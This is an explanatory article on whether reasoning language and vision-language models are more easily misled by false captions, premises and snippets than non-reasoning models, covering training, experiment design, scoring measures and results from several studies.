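# Are reasoning models more easily misled by false context than non-reasoning models, and why?

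## What reasoning models are and what it means to mislead one

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token from its whole context, which includes the user's request, any accompanying documents or images, and everything the model has written so far. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its answer. OpenAI popularized reasoning models with o1-preview in September 2024, and other developers soon released their own. Reasoning models tend to do better than ordinary language models in mathematics, logic and programming, where answers take several steps to reach.

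How well reasoning models handle false context is less obvious. Users misremember, web pages contain errors, and captions end up beside the wrong photograph. Suppose someone uploads a photo of a man in a black cap with the caption "A man in a red cap" and asks what colour the cap is. The photo is enough to answer the question, but the caption contradicts it. Is a model that reasons at length more likely to answer "red" than a comparable model that answers at once? This example is invented, but *Seeing Is Not Checking* (Lyu, Shi and Wang, 2026) illustrates its experiment with a real picture of a black cap and a false sentence describing it as red.

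### The thinking trace

A reasoning model writes a thinking trace before its final answer, usually between a pair of tags. If a user asks about the colour of a man's cap in a captioned image, the model might write that the user wants a colour, that the man is standing outdoors, that the cap looks black, that the caption mentions red, and that the cap still looks black on a second look. The field calls this text "thinking", but the model generates it token by token, like the rest of its output, and each sentence joins the context for all the sentences that follow.

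An instruct model is a reasoning model's sibling or base version, which its developers did not train to reason at length. It may still show a few lines of working, but it answers more or less directly. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family, for instance, comes in thinking and non-thinking variants of the same sizes. Other developers combine both behaviours in one model with a thinking mode, a setting that turns lengthy reasoning on or off.

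### How developers train a model to reason

Developers usually train reasoning models with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, according to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026).

Supervised fine-tuning is imitation. The developers collect questions together with worked solutions, each made up of a reasoning trace and a final answer, and adjust the network so that it assigns a higher probability to those solutions. Since the network works token by token, *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) writes the quantity to maximise as a sum over the tokens of the solution:

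log p(solution | question) = Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | question, token₁ … tokenᵢ₋₁)

The model mostly learns from this the form of a worked solution: how it opens, how the problem is broken up, and where steps get checked.

Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts. The best documented case is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe in detail. During training the model writes sixteen attempts at each question. A program then checks each attempt, comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running code against a set of tests. A correct answer earns a reward, and so does putting the reasoning inside the proper tags. The algorithm next computes how far each attempt stands above or below its group:

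advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four of the sixteen attempts are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. All sixteen follow the required format, so the format reward cancels out. The mean reward for correctness is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, which gives each correct attempt an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, within limits on how much a single step can change the model.

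The reward does not depend on whether the trace was true. The method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it verifies only the final answer. *Native Reasoning Models* notes that it reinforces any trace that ends in a correct answer. If a model wrote "the cap is red" halfway through but still gave the correct answer, "black", it would receive the full reward.

Reinforcement learning still shapes the trace indirectly. Guo and colleagues first trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate. As training went on, its traces grew longer and began to include verification, reflection and alternative approaches, and the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. The developers had not explicitly taught any of this. Because R1-Zero's traces were hard to follow and mixed English with Chinese, they added fine-tuning on thousands of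 readable examples for the released R1.

Like reasoning models, instruct models commonly go through some form of reinforcement learning, so that step alone doesn't distinguish the two. In Qwen3-VL, the two variants diverge earlier, during fine-tuning. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the non-thinking models are fine-tuned on data in a standard format, while the thinking models are fine-tuned on data that spells out the reasoning. Two variants of the same model can therefore differ in both the amount and the kind of training, which complicates any comparison of them.

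### Images as tokens, and attention

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. In Qwen3-VL, a network called the vision encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, each a list of numbers describing one small patch. A second, much smaller network merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one visual token with the same dimensions as the language model's word tokens. The photo of the man therefore enters the context as a sequence of visual tokens, some carrying information about the cap, alongside the text of the caption and the question. The visual tokens stay in the context while the model writes.

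Attention is how the network draws on its context. In a standard attention layer, the network gives every earlier token a weight, whether the token came from the picture or from text. The weights add up to one, and the layer blends the tokens' information in those proportions. If the patches that show the cap get a large weight, their content contributes heavily to the calculation at that step. Because the total is fixed, a thousand new tokens of reasoning can leave less weight for the image. A model performs many such operations in parallel, so any single figure for "attention to the image" is an average, and a token with a high weight may not determine the answer. Some newer models use a variant that needs less computation in most of their layers. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes Qwen3.5 as using it in three of every four layers.

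When a vision-language model writes "let me look again" in its reasoning trace, it receives no new image unless it has a tool for cropping or zooming. The visual tokens from the original image are still in place, but their weight can change, and so can the way later steps use their content. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies whether such phrases lead the model to actually re-examine the image or are only wording learned in training.

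Visual grounding is the dependence of an answer on what the image shows. A model can also answer from its language prior, which is what it predicts from text statistics alone, such as a ball at a baseball game. Without the photo, a model could still name a colour for the man's cap, probably one that often occurs with caps in writing. Developers try to keep questions that can be answered without the image out of training. When preparing the worked solutions used to start off its thinking models, the Qwen Team discarded visual mathematics problems that a text model could solve without the picture.

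### Where a false statement can come from

A misleading cue is a statement or mark in the model's context that points to a wrong answer even though evidence for the right one is available. If the user had typed the caption without attaching the photo, "red" would be a reasonable answer, and the model would not count as misled.

The most familiar source of a false claim is the prompt, as with the caption under the photo. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) places a wrong caption next to a question about an image. The question itself can also contain a false assumption. For example, "Which team does his red cap belong to?" assumes that the cap is red. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) studies such assumptions in questions about health, science and general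 knowledge. The claim can also come from a retrieved document, such as a news page that a search tool fetched and pasted into the context. In all these cases someone other than the model supplied the claim, and the model can have decent reasons for going along with it. The user may have been there when the photo was taken, and the light may have been poor.

The false statement can also appear in the image. Someone might print "red cap" across the bottom of the photo or stick a label on the cap. The false words and the true colour then both reach the language model as visual tokens. VLMs are trained extensively to read text in images; the Qwen Team describes about 30 million in-house samples for text recognition. Relying more on the image and less on the typed prompt would therefore not protect a model from this kind of cue.

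Finally, the statement can come from the model's own earlier reasoning. A perceptual slip early in the trace may produce the sentence "The man is wearing a red cap", and the model then generates the rest with that sentence in its context. Slips are rare and irregular, so researchers plant them. Lyu and colleagues write a false sentence at the start of the thinking trace and let the model continue from there. This gives every model the same claim in the same position. It also rules out deference to the user as an explanation. A model may go along with a user's caption because its training rewards following instructions, but the planted sentence doesn't come from a user. Shi and colleagues create a similar situation without writing anything false. They let the model reason about one picture and then swap it for a near-identical one with a different answer, as if a photo of a red cap were replaced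 with the photo of the black one, so a trace that was accurate when the model wrote it becomes wrong.

These sources overlap. For example, a model that copies the caption into its trace ("the cap is red, as the caption indicates") makes the user's claim its own.

Two measures recur in the experiments. Cue following means giving the wrong answer the cue points to, here "red". The accuracy drop is accuracy without the cue minus accuracy with it, in percentage points. If a model names the colour correctly in 90 of 100 such photos without captions and in 70 with false captions, its accuracy drop is 20 points. Wrongly answering "navy" when the caption says "red" adds to the drop but does not count as cue following.

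### Being misled and hallucinating

A hallucination is a confident statement that the input or the facts do not support, whether or not anyone planted a cue. If a model describes the photo without seeing the caption and writes that the man's cap is red, or that he is carrying an umbrella when he is not, it has hallucinated without being misled.

"Misled" refers to the cause of an error, while "hallucination" describes the finished text, so both terms can apply to the same answer, such as "the cap is red". Running the model again without the caption tests whether the caption caused the error. If the answer changes back to "black", it did. If the answer is still "red", the error came from the model's perception or its expectations.

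Most uses of the word "hallucination" do not make this distinction. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, complain that researchers apply it to factual errors, departures from a source, faulty reasoning and even admissions of uncertainty, often without defining it. They would reserve it for confident error. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, attribute part of the confusion to a change in meaning. Machine translation researchers used the term for output unrelated to the source text, and later writers extended it to any fluent falsehood. For vision-language models, *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) includes output that conflicts with either the image or established knowledge.

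Liu and colleagues also require a conflict policy, a rule that fixes which source counts as true when two disagree. If the rule favours the photo, "red" is a hallucination even though the caption supports it. If the task is to summarise the caption, "red" is correct and "black" is wrong. Benchmarks often leave the rule unstated, so a count of hallucinations can mix errors that a cue induced with errors the model made unprompted. The two kinds of error also interact, because an unprompted error in the trace becomes a false statement that the model has to handle in the rest of its reasoning. Reports that reasoning models hallucinate more therefore don't by themselves show that false context misleads these models more easily.

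### Why reasoning might help, and why it might hurt

There is good reason to expect reasoning to protect a model from false context. An instruct model that answers in one word has to resolve the conflict between caption and photo while computing that word. A reasoning model can first describe the cap in its trace, then turn to the caption, notice that the two disagree, and give a reason for preferring the photo. Once the trace includes "the cap is black", both the trace and the photo support the correct answer. Training should favour this behaviour, since attempts in which the model catches a mistake end in correct answers more often and so receive more reward. R1-Zero developed its checking habits under this kind of training. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) derives a testable prediction for exam questions that contain irrelevant passages. If writing out the steps helps a model recognise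 such a passage and set it aside, models that reason by default should lose less accuracy when one is present.

The fact that the trace becomes context also supports the opposite expectation. If the trace begins by accepting the caption, the next lines may build on it: a red cap suggests a particular team, the team suggests a match day, and the match day explains the crowd in the background. Each step is plausible given the one before, and each restates the false colour in new words. By the time the model answers, the visual tokens for the cap have not changed, but the context also contains several paragraphs in which the cap is red. Kim and colleagues call this kind of elaboration on a flawed premise a "snowball". Shi and colleagues call it textual inertia, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compares it to confirmation bias,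 with invented details accumulating around an early guess. Training may do little to prevent it. The reward does not depend on whether the intermediate steps are true, and Lyu and colleagues point out that the traces used to train VLMs are mostly consistent from beginning to end, so a model gets little practice in overturning a sentence already in its trace.

Both arguments are about a difference between models, so the protective view would be right if a reasoning model followed false captions often but still less often than its instruct sibling. Each argument could also hold in different settings. Much depends on whether the model tests the false claim or takes it as given when the claim first appears in its trace, and testing may be easier in some settings than in others. The model can compare a false sentence about a written passage with the passage word for word, but it has to compare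 a false sentence about the cap with a patch of visual tokens, because the cap's colour is not in words anywhere until the model writes it down.

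## How to set up a fair comparison and score it

A fair test of whether reasoning makes a model easier to mislead compares two models, or two settings of one model, that differ in little besides reasoning. It also needs a score for how much a misleading cue moved each of them. Both choices matter. For example, the same answers can make the reasoning model look more easily misled on one score and less easily misled on another.

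### One model with thinking on and off

The closest match is a single model with its thinking mode on and then off, because the weights and the question stay the same and only a signal in the prompt format changes. To turn thinking off in Alibaba's Qwen3, the software starts the reply with an opening and a closing thinking tag with nothing between them, and the model continues with its answer. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the model learned both modes. The developers took a version that had already been through reinforcement learning for reasoning and fine-tuned it on a mixture of long traces, which that version had written itself, and direct answers to tasks ranging from coding to role-play. Smaller models such as Qwen3-8B learned both modes by imitating the large ones.

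This comparison isolates the effect of writing a trace. It cannot measure the effect of reasoning training, because the model had that training in both settings. If reinforcement learning had made Qwen3 easier to mislead, equally with and without a trace, the difference between the two settings would be zero.

Even here, the sampling settings can change along with the thinking. The Qwen developers sampled answers at a temperature (a setting for randomness in the choice of tokens) of 0.6 with thinking on, but used 0.7 and added a penalty on repetition with thinking off. Anyone who copies those settings can't attribute a difference in results to thinking alone. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) avoided this by having the model take the most probable token at every step in both modes.

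A bigger worry is that a model may still reason at length with thinking turned off. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B competition mathematics problems with thinking off, and its answers still averaged 4,062 tokens, compared with 1,729 for an older instruct model. The thinking block was empty, but the reasoning appeared in the visible answer. A second language model judged that such reasoning was present in 92 to 100% of the answers that three sizes of Qwen3 gave to mathematics and science problems. The prompt in the paper's worked example encourages this by asking for step-by-step reasoning. An experiment that accepts only a letter or a single word as the answer leaves much less room for such reasoning.

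Further training can also make a model's thinking-off mode more like its thinking mode. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, examined nine checkpoints that had improved at competition mathematics through further training with thinking off. They found the direction in the network's internal activations that separates the two modes, then shifted each checkpoint's activations back along it by as much as training had moved them. This removed between 42% and 79% of the accuracy gain. A researcher who used such a checkpoint as the non-reasoning control would therefore have a control that partly reasons.

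The opposite problem is that a model allowed to think may not do so. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) let two Claude models think about pictures. Haiku 5.5 did so in 99% of calls and Sonnet 5.5 in only 31%, even at high effort. This dilutes any measured effect of thinking. Suppose thinking lowers a model's accuracy by 10 points whenever it happens. If it happens in 31% of calls, and the remaining calls turn out as they would with thinking off, the measured drop is 3.1 points. Keeping only the calls with a reasoning trace doesn't solve the problem, because the model decides when to think. It may do so mostly on the questions that are hardest for it, where a false statement would have done more damage anyway. It is better to compare the two settings as assigned and report how often each produced a trace.

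### Pairs with different weights

When a developer releases separate Thinking and Instruct versions of a model, they are the obvious pair to compare. Shi and colleagues use such pairs in VisualSwap, their image-swap test. Because the two versions also differ in training, the comparison can't separate the effect of the reasoning trace from the effect of training. In Qwen3-VL, even the mix of text and images differs. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, about a third of the general fine-tuning set is text without images, compared with about half of the long-reasoning set used to start off the Thinking models. If the Thinking version then follows a caption over a photo more often, the cause may be the long trace or the larger share of text in its training.

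The label "Instruct" doesn't guarantee short answers either. In *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 9,932 tokens per answer on a set of competition mathematics problems and 445 on graduate-level science questions. They caution against comparing accuracy between models with different training histories. Their figures are also a reason to count tokens on the actual test questions before treating an instruct model as one that answers directly.

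A base model and a reasoning model fine-tuned from it are more closely matched. In their study of wrong captions, Zhao and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with five reasoning models that other groups had made from it by reinforcement learning. Any difference between the base model and one of the five comes from the extra training, but each group used a different combination of data, rewards and formats. On CV-Bench, a test of basic visual skills, the base model scored 78.6% with no cue present and the five reasoning models ranged from 72.7% to 82.3%, so a single fine-tune is weak evidence about reasoning training in general.

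With enough computing power, a researcher can train both models in the pair. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one base model twice, once on 80,000 mathematics examples with long reasoning and once on 80,000 with direct answers. They were studying mode switching, but the same method would suit a test with misleading cues. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the long answers came from DeepSeek-R1 and the direct ones from an existing collection.

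### Effort levels and emptied thinking blocks

Some models accept an effort level, such as none, low, medium or high. Testing more than two levels shows whether an effect grows steadily with reasoning or appears all at once. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) measured how much meaningless text disturbs the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at several effort levels. The disturbance fell sharply between none and low. The worst-affected questions did not improve between medium and high, so an experiment that compared only those two levels would have missed the benefit.

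An effort level controls the length of the reasoning trace only loosely, so a higher level may add a lot of text on one question and hardly any on the next. Qwen3 allows a firm limit, where the software stops the trace at a chosen length and inserts a sentence telling the model to answer now. However, this can cut a trace off just before the model would have compared the caption with the photo.

Some reasoning models have no setting that turns reasoning off. For these, a researcher can fill in the thinking block in advance and close it, as *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) does with one sentence saying that the thinking is finished. Qwen3's switch works similarly, but Qwen3 was trained to answer after an empty thinking block. For a model without that training, the prefilled block is unlike what it saw in training. Some models start reasoning again anyway, according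 to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025).

Zhao and colleagues tried a closed block on their five vision-language fine-tunes. Accuracy rose by as much as 6 points on some tests and fell by as much as 2 on others. The models' uncertainty, measured by how widely they spread probability over possible answer tokens, rose every time, even where accuracy improved. This complicates any test with a cue, because if a false caption did more damage with the block closed, the cause might be the missing reasoning, or it might be that the model was less sure of its answer to begin with.

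### Length and ability

A difference in answer length can be mistaken for an effect of reasoning. Senthil Kumar ran Qwen3 in both modes on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with rules that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. Thinking lowered the pass rate on rules about exact form by 8.5 points. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the drop was only about 2 points, presumably because a longer answer has more places for a stray comma. The matched pairs were at most 58% of the total and left out the cases where thinking changed the length most, so the smaller figure doesn't isolate the effect of thinking either. In a test with misleading cues, the simplest way to avoid this problem is again to score a single letter or word.

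None of these designs removes the difference in ability, so the scoring has to account for it. Reasoning models usually score higher before anyone adds a cue, which leaves them with more correct answers to lose and less room to improve.

### Five scores

Write a₀ for accuracy without the cue and a₁ for accuracy with it, both as fractions. Five scores are in use or easy to compute:

accuracy with the cue = a₁

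accuracy drop = a₀ − a₁

relative drop = (a₀ − a₁) / a₀

change in the odds of error = [(1 − a₁) / a₁] ÷ [(1 − a₀) / a₀]

cue following among solved items = (items solved without the cue that get the cued wrong answer with it) / (items solved without the cue)

In the earlier example, false captions reduced a model's correct answers from 90 to 70 on 100 photos of caps. The relative drop is 22% (20 out of 90). The odds of error rise from 10 to 90 (0.11) to 30 to 70 (0.43), an increase by a factor of about 3.9. Calculating cue following requires the answers for individual photos as well as the totals. Suppose that, of the 90 photos the model originally got right, it now gives the caption's colour for 18 and another wrong colour for 4, while it correctly answers 2 that it originally got wrong. Cue following is then 18 out of 90, or 20%.

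Accuracy with the cue matters most to someone choosing a model for a job where false captions are common. But it mixes ability with resistance to false captions, so a strong model that often follows them can still score higher than a weak one that never does.

The accuracy drop adjusts for differences in starting accuracy, but it can grow because either of the two scores being compared has changed. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) shows this with a different task, in which models evaluate sources. Turning thinking on in Qwen3-32B increased the effect of a plausible-looking presentation from 0.11 to 0.24 on the study's index. The effect grew because the score for minimal presentation fell, while the score for plausible presentation hardly changed.

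The relative drop and the odds ratio suit different accounts of how a cue lowers accuracy. If a false caption makes a model miss a fixed share of the questions it would have got right, easy and hard alike, the relative drop measures that share. If the caption instead adds a fixed weight against the right answer, it will change a hesitant answer more readily than a confident one, and the odds are the better scale. But the odds ratio is unreliable when accuracy without the cue is close to 100%. For a given accuracy with the cue, a model that starts at 99% gets about twice the ratio of one that starts at 98%, and a few badly worded questions could account for that one-point difference.

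Cue following comes closest to the everyday meaning of "misled". A stronger model solves more questions, and harder ones, so the fairest version of this measure counts only questions that both models solve without the cue.

### Changes that cancel out

In the cap example, the model lost 22 correct answers and gained 2, for a net change of 20 and a gross change of 24. The two figures can be much further apart. Senthil Kumar found that thinking left the prompt-level score of Tencent's Hunyuan-7B unchanged at 63.40%, although 23.5% of the prompts switched between pass and fail, in nearly equal numbers each way.

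Zhang and colleagues give the distinction a formula. Let Δᵢ be the change in a model's chance of answering question i correctly once some text is added. Over N questions,

net change = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_N) / N

gross change = (|Δ₁| + … + |Δ_N|) / N

One study placed 10,000 tokens of invented words before exam questions. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4's score on one broad exam fell by a net 2.1 points, but the gross change was 4.6 points. On the tenth of questions where it lost the most, its score fell by 26.2 points on average.

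Estimating Δᵢ requires repeated runs. A model with an even chance of getting a question right will give different results on two identical runs half the time, and counting those switches as effects of the cue would inflate the gross change. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked each question twenty times with the added text and twenty times without it. They also drew two sets of answers at random from the runs without added text, measured the gross change between them, and subtracted it as the amount due to chance. Chance also affects measures of cue following. If solved questions are selected from a single run without the cue, some will be lucky guesses, and the model would get a few of those wrong on a second run anyway. Using one set of runs to select the solved questions and another to measure the cue's effect avoids this problem.

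A fair comparison also needs a control with neutral text about as long as the cue, because extra text can change answers regardless of its content, and sometimes improves them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on graduate-level science questions when the invented words were added. If a false claim brought a similar gain just by adding text, that gain could hide much of the harm done by the claim's content.

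The last control is a helpful cue, a true statement in the same position as the false one. It tests whether a model is especially susceptible to false statements or relies on text in general. When Zhao and colleagues replaced their wrong captions with correct ones, accuracy rose substantially. Adding a disclaimer had improved accuracy with wrong captions but reduced it with correct ones, so the models were relying on the caption in both cases.

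### The SciAux experiment

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with most of these controls in *Thinking in a Crowd*. (This is a different team from the one that tested wrong captions.) They selected 6,828 multiple-choice questions that don't need an image from ScienceQA, an existing set of school-style questions on topics from biology and physics to figures of speech. Each question comes with a short lecture on the relevant background. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote six snippets for each question: two helpful, two irrelevant and two misleading. The three kinds are similar in length, averaging 34 to 37 tokens. The team called the resulting dataset SciAux.

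One question asks whether it is an apostrophe or a paradox to say that nobody goes to a certain restaurant any more because it is too crowded. The answer is paradox. One misleading snippet defines a paradox as a statement that exaggerates for effect, and an irrelevant snippet explains hyperbole.

Two models with a thinking mode, Qwen3-8B and Hunyuan-7B-Instruct, answered every question with thinking on and off. The prompt gave the snippet first, then the question and the options. Without any snippet, Qwen scored 86.35% with thinking off and 96.22% with it on, and Hunyuan scored 70.09% and 83.06%. The table shows the effect of the misleading snippets, with the figure for thinking off first in each cell, then the figure for thinking on. The accuracies are published figures, and the other numbers are calculated from them.

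| Model and misleading snippet | Accuracy with cue (%) | Drop (points) | Relative drop (%) | Odds of error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, first | 76.20 / 79.87 | 10.15 / 16.35 | 11.8 / 17.0 | 2.0 / 6.4 |
| Qwen, second | 74.34 / 77.30 | 12.01 / 18.92 | 13.9 / 19.7 | 2.2 / 7.5 |
| Qwen, both | 74.87 / 77.03 | 11.48 / 19.19 | 13.3 / 19.9 | 2.1 / 7.6 |
| Hunyuan, first | 69.70 / 71.15 | 0.39 / 11.91 | 0.6 / 14.3 | 1.0 / 2.0 |
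| Hunyuan, second | 63.50 / 68.61 | 6.59 / 14.45 | 9.4 / 17.4 | 1.3 / 2.2 |
| Hunyuan, both | 63.59 / 62.48 | 6.50 / 20.58 | 9.3 / 24.8 | 1.3 / 2.9 |

The top row shows how to calculate the odds figures. With thinking off, Qwen's odds of error rise by a factor of 2.0, from 13.65/86.35 (0.158) to 23.80/76.20 (0.312). With thinking on, they rise by a factor of 6.4, from 3.78/96.22 (0.039) to 20.13/79.87 (0.252).

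Thinking loses more than direct answering in every row and on every measure of loss, but the size of the difference depends on the measure. If the first snippet had hurt Qwen's thinking mode exactly as much as its direct answers, thinking mode would have ended at 86.1% assuming equal drops in points, 84.9% assuming equal relative drops, and 92.8% assuming equal changes in the odds. It actually ended at 79.9%, below all three. The excess loss looks far larger in odds than in points.

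With thinking off, the irrelevant snippets raised Hunyuan's accuracy by about 3 points, though the experiment doesn't show why. From that higher baseline, the first misleading snippet lowered accuracy by 3.3 points instead of 0.4. With thinking on, it lowered accuracy by 11.4 points. The irrelevant snippets slightly hurt Qwen, and the same correction gives drops of 9.3 points with thinking off and 14.8 with it on. The gap between the modes narrows for both models but remains wide. Qwen's odds ratio with thinking on falls from 6.4 to 4.5 only because its baseline accuracy is 1.5 points lower, since odds ratios are sensitive to small changes in accuracy near 100%.

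Helpful snippets provide a rough check on whether thinking just makes a model respond more to any text. The first helpful snippet raised Qwen's accuracy by 3.93 points with thinking off and by 0.83 with it on, but accuracy with thinking on was already 96%, which left little to gain. Comparing the odds of error partly corrects for this, and the snippet still helped less with thinking on. It divided Qwen's odds of error by about 1.5 with thinking off and 1.3 with it on. For Hunyuan the figures were 1.9 and 1.7. So the thinking mode lost more from false snippets without gaining more from true ones. Perhaps a model that reasons can supply the true background itself, so a snippet that states it helps less. Adding a true snippet to a false one also recovered most of the lost accuracy. With the first helpful and the first misleading snippet together, Qwen's thinking mode lost 3.2 points, compared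 with 16.35 for the misleading snippet alone.

SciAux is a limited test of whether models are misled. Its misleading snippets are general statements that don't name an answer option, so it can't cleanly measure how often a model follows a cue. Not all of the snippets push towards a wrong answer. The second misleading snippet for the restaurant question describes the apostrophe only as a punctuation mark, which if anything makes the wrong option less attractive. That snippet can't be typical, because the second snippets did more harm overall than the first. Zhao and colleagues also report only one accuracy for each condition, with no repeated runs.

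### Does thinking amplify the error?

Zhao and colleagues write that the drop in accuracy is "amplified by the thinking process", and the table supports this. They also write that thinking "reinforces the degree of error", which is true only if "error" means the drop in accuracy. With the first misleading snippet in the prompt, Qwen got 20.1% of the questions wrong with thinking on and 23.8% with it off, so a user who expected such snippets would have got more correct answers by leaving thinking on.

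Accuracy was lower with thinking on in only one row, Hunyuan with both misleading snippets, where it was 63.59% with thinking off and 62.48% with it on, a gap of 1.11 points. Without any snippets, about 28% of Hunyuan's answers changed between right and wrong when thinking was switched on or off. If a similar share changed here, the gap's standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) would be about 0.64 points. The gap is less than two standard errors and comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence that thinking reduced the model's accuracy.

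The larger drop with thinking on can also be described as a shrinking advantage. Qwen scored 9.87 points higher with thinking on than off when it saw no snippet, but only 3.67 points higher when it saw the first misleading one. The advantage shrank by 6.20 points, which is also how much larger the drop was with thinking on. We can't tell from the accuracies alone whether to describe this as extra harm from thinking or as false text removing most of the benefit of thinking.

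It would help to know which questions each mode lost after the first misleading snippet was added. Without snippets, Qwen answered 85.31% of the questions correctly in both modes, 10.91% only with thinking on and 1.05% only with it off. Its correct answers to the questions that needed thinking were probably easier to overturn. In the extreme case, the thinking mode lost all of those questions, and only 5.44 of its 16.35 lost points came from questions that both modes could solve. With thinking off, at least 9.10 of the 10.15 lost points must have come from those shared questions. Qwen would then have been misled less often on the shared questions with thinking on than with it off. The real split is unlikely to be so extreme, but it is consistent with the published totals, and only a count of answers on the shared questions could rule it out.

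## Misleading text in questions without images

In the SciAux experiment, false background notes reduced two models' accuracy more with thinking on than with it off. Results from other tests with false text and no images are more mixed. In the largest of these tests, thinking mostly reduces the damage, and in another, whether it helps or hurts depends on the model. Some of the most alarming figures come from experiments that didn't test any model with its reasoning turned off. These experiments show that added text can mislead reasoning models, but not whether the same models would do better if they answered directly.

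### False assumptions in the question

Sathyanathan and colleagues built their test from about 13,000 claims. Most came from a game in which players wrote deliberately tricky statements about Wikipedia articles, and the rest concerned health and science. Each claim appears in five queries that presuppose it more and more strongly. One false claim is that the Great Sphinx of Giza stands east of the Nile. In the first query, the user asks neutrally whether this is true. In the second, the user mentions having heard it, and in the third, calls it widely accepted and asks for further evidence. In the fourth, the user asks for help with an article confirming the claim, and in the fifth, demands a report that confirms it.

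A second language model judged whether each response agreed with the claim, disagreed with it or stayed neutral. For a false claim, only disagreement counted as accurate. The judge's labels closely matched those of human annotators on a sample of about 400 responses.

The team tested six models with thinking on and off, or at the nearest available settings (medium and minimal effort for GPT-5 Mini). The table covers only false claims. In each cell, the first figure is for the setting with less thinking. The accuracies are published figures, and the drops are the differences between them.

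| Model | Accuracy on neutral query (%) | Drop when the user calls the claim widely accepted (points) | Drop when the user demands a report (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 72.7 / 78.8 | 24.8 / 15.4 | 57.2 / 49.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.7 / 80.0 | 13.0 / 10.5 | 38.2 / 24.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 73.2 / 78.9 | 8.1 / 11.0 | 26.7 / 26.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79.2 / 79.2 | 16.0 / 12.5 | 24.9 / 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.7 / 84.7 | 5.0 / 10.2 | 22.5 / 24.0 |
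| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.9 / 84.0 | 8.3 / 7.6 | 37.6 / 25.2 |

Thinking made the drop smaller in four of the six models for the "widely accepted" query and in five of the six for the demand, although for Qwen3 32B the difference was under a point. This is the opposite of the SciAux result. Differences in ability are also less likely to distort this comparison, because the two settings start within about 6 points of each other, compared with 10 to 13 points in SciAux.

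With thinking on, Qwen3 8B became more likely to disagree with any claim, true or false, which accounts for part of its improvement on false claims. Its accuracy on false claims, averaged over the five queries, rose from 54.7% to 67.2%, but its accuracy on true claims fell from 76.8% to 69.8%. GPT-OSS 20B improved on both kinds of claim, but the team turned its reasoning off with an empty thinking block, which may itself have lowered its accuracy without reasoning.

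Gemini 2.5 Flash is the main exception in the table. When the user asked for help with an article, it rejected 73.6% of false claims with thinking off and 68.1% with it on. The rate was higher with thinking off partly because the model endorsed fewer claims overall, supporting only 64.4% of the true ones, compared with 86.8% with thinking on.

Even with thinking on, the models failed to reject between 37% and 70% of false claims when the user demanded a report. In some of these cases, the model may have written a one-sided report only because it was asked to, and the judge's labels don't distinguish following that instruction from accepting the claim. Thinking also made the models take a side more often. On claims with mixed evidence, where a neutral response is accurate, it lowered GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy from 25.7% to 7.9%.

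Thinking helps here but hurts in SciAux, possibly because the query here is about the false claim itself, so working on the task means working on the claim. In SciAux, the false statement was background to a different question, and the model could rely on it without examining it.

### False medical claims at different effort levels

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the SciAux arrangement. It uses 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions, with a false claim written by a language model to support each wrong option. In the main version of the test, the tested model receives the question and one of these claims. In one example, a model switches from the correct management of a melanoma to the wrong one when given a false treatment threshold attributed to an authority.

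Average accuracy across 11 combinations of model and effort level fell from 71.1% to 38.0% when the questions included a false claim. Of the answers that had been correct, 51.5% became wrong, including 45.4% that switched to the option the false claim supported. These figures probably overstate the effect somewhat, because clinicians who reviewed a sample judged the original answer still correct in only 84.3% of cases.

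Three of the models allow a full comparison between effort levels. The last column of the table is the product of the first two and gives the correct answers lost as a share of all questions.

| Model and effort | Correct without the claim (%) | Share of those lost (%) | Lost answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, none / medium | 74.9 / 81.3 | 39.6 / 36.1 | 29.7 / 29.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low / high | 83.1 / 83.5 | 61.7 / 65.0 | 51.3 / 54.3 |
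| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, minimal / medium | 71.0 / 77.6 | 37.5 / 54.0 | 26.6 / 41.9 |

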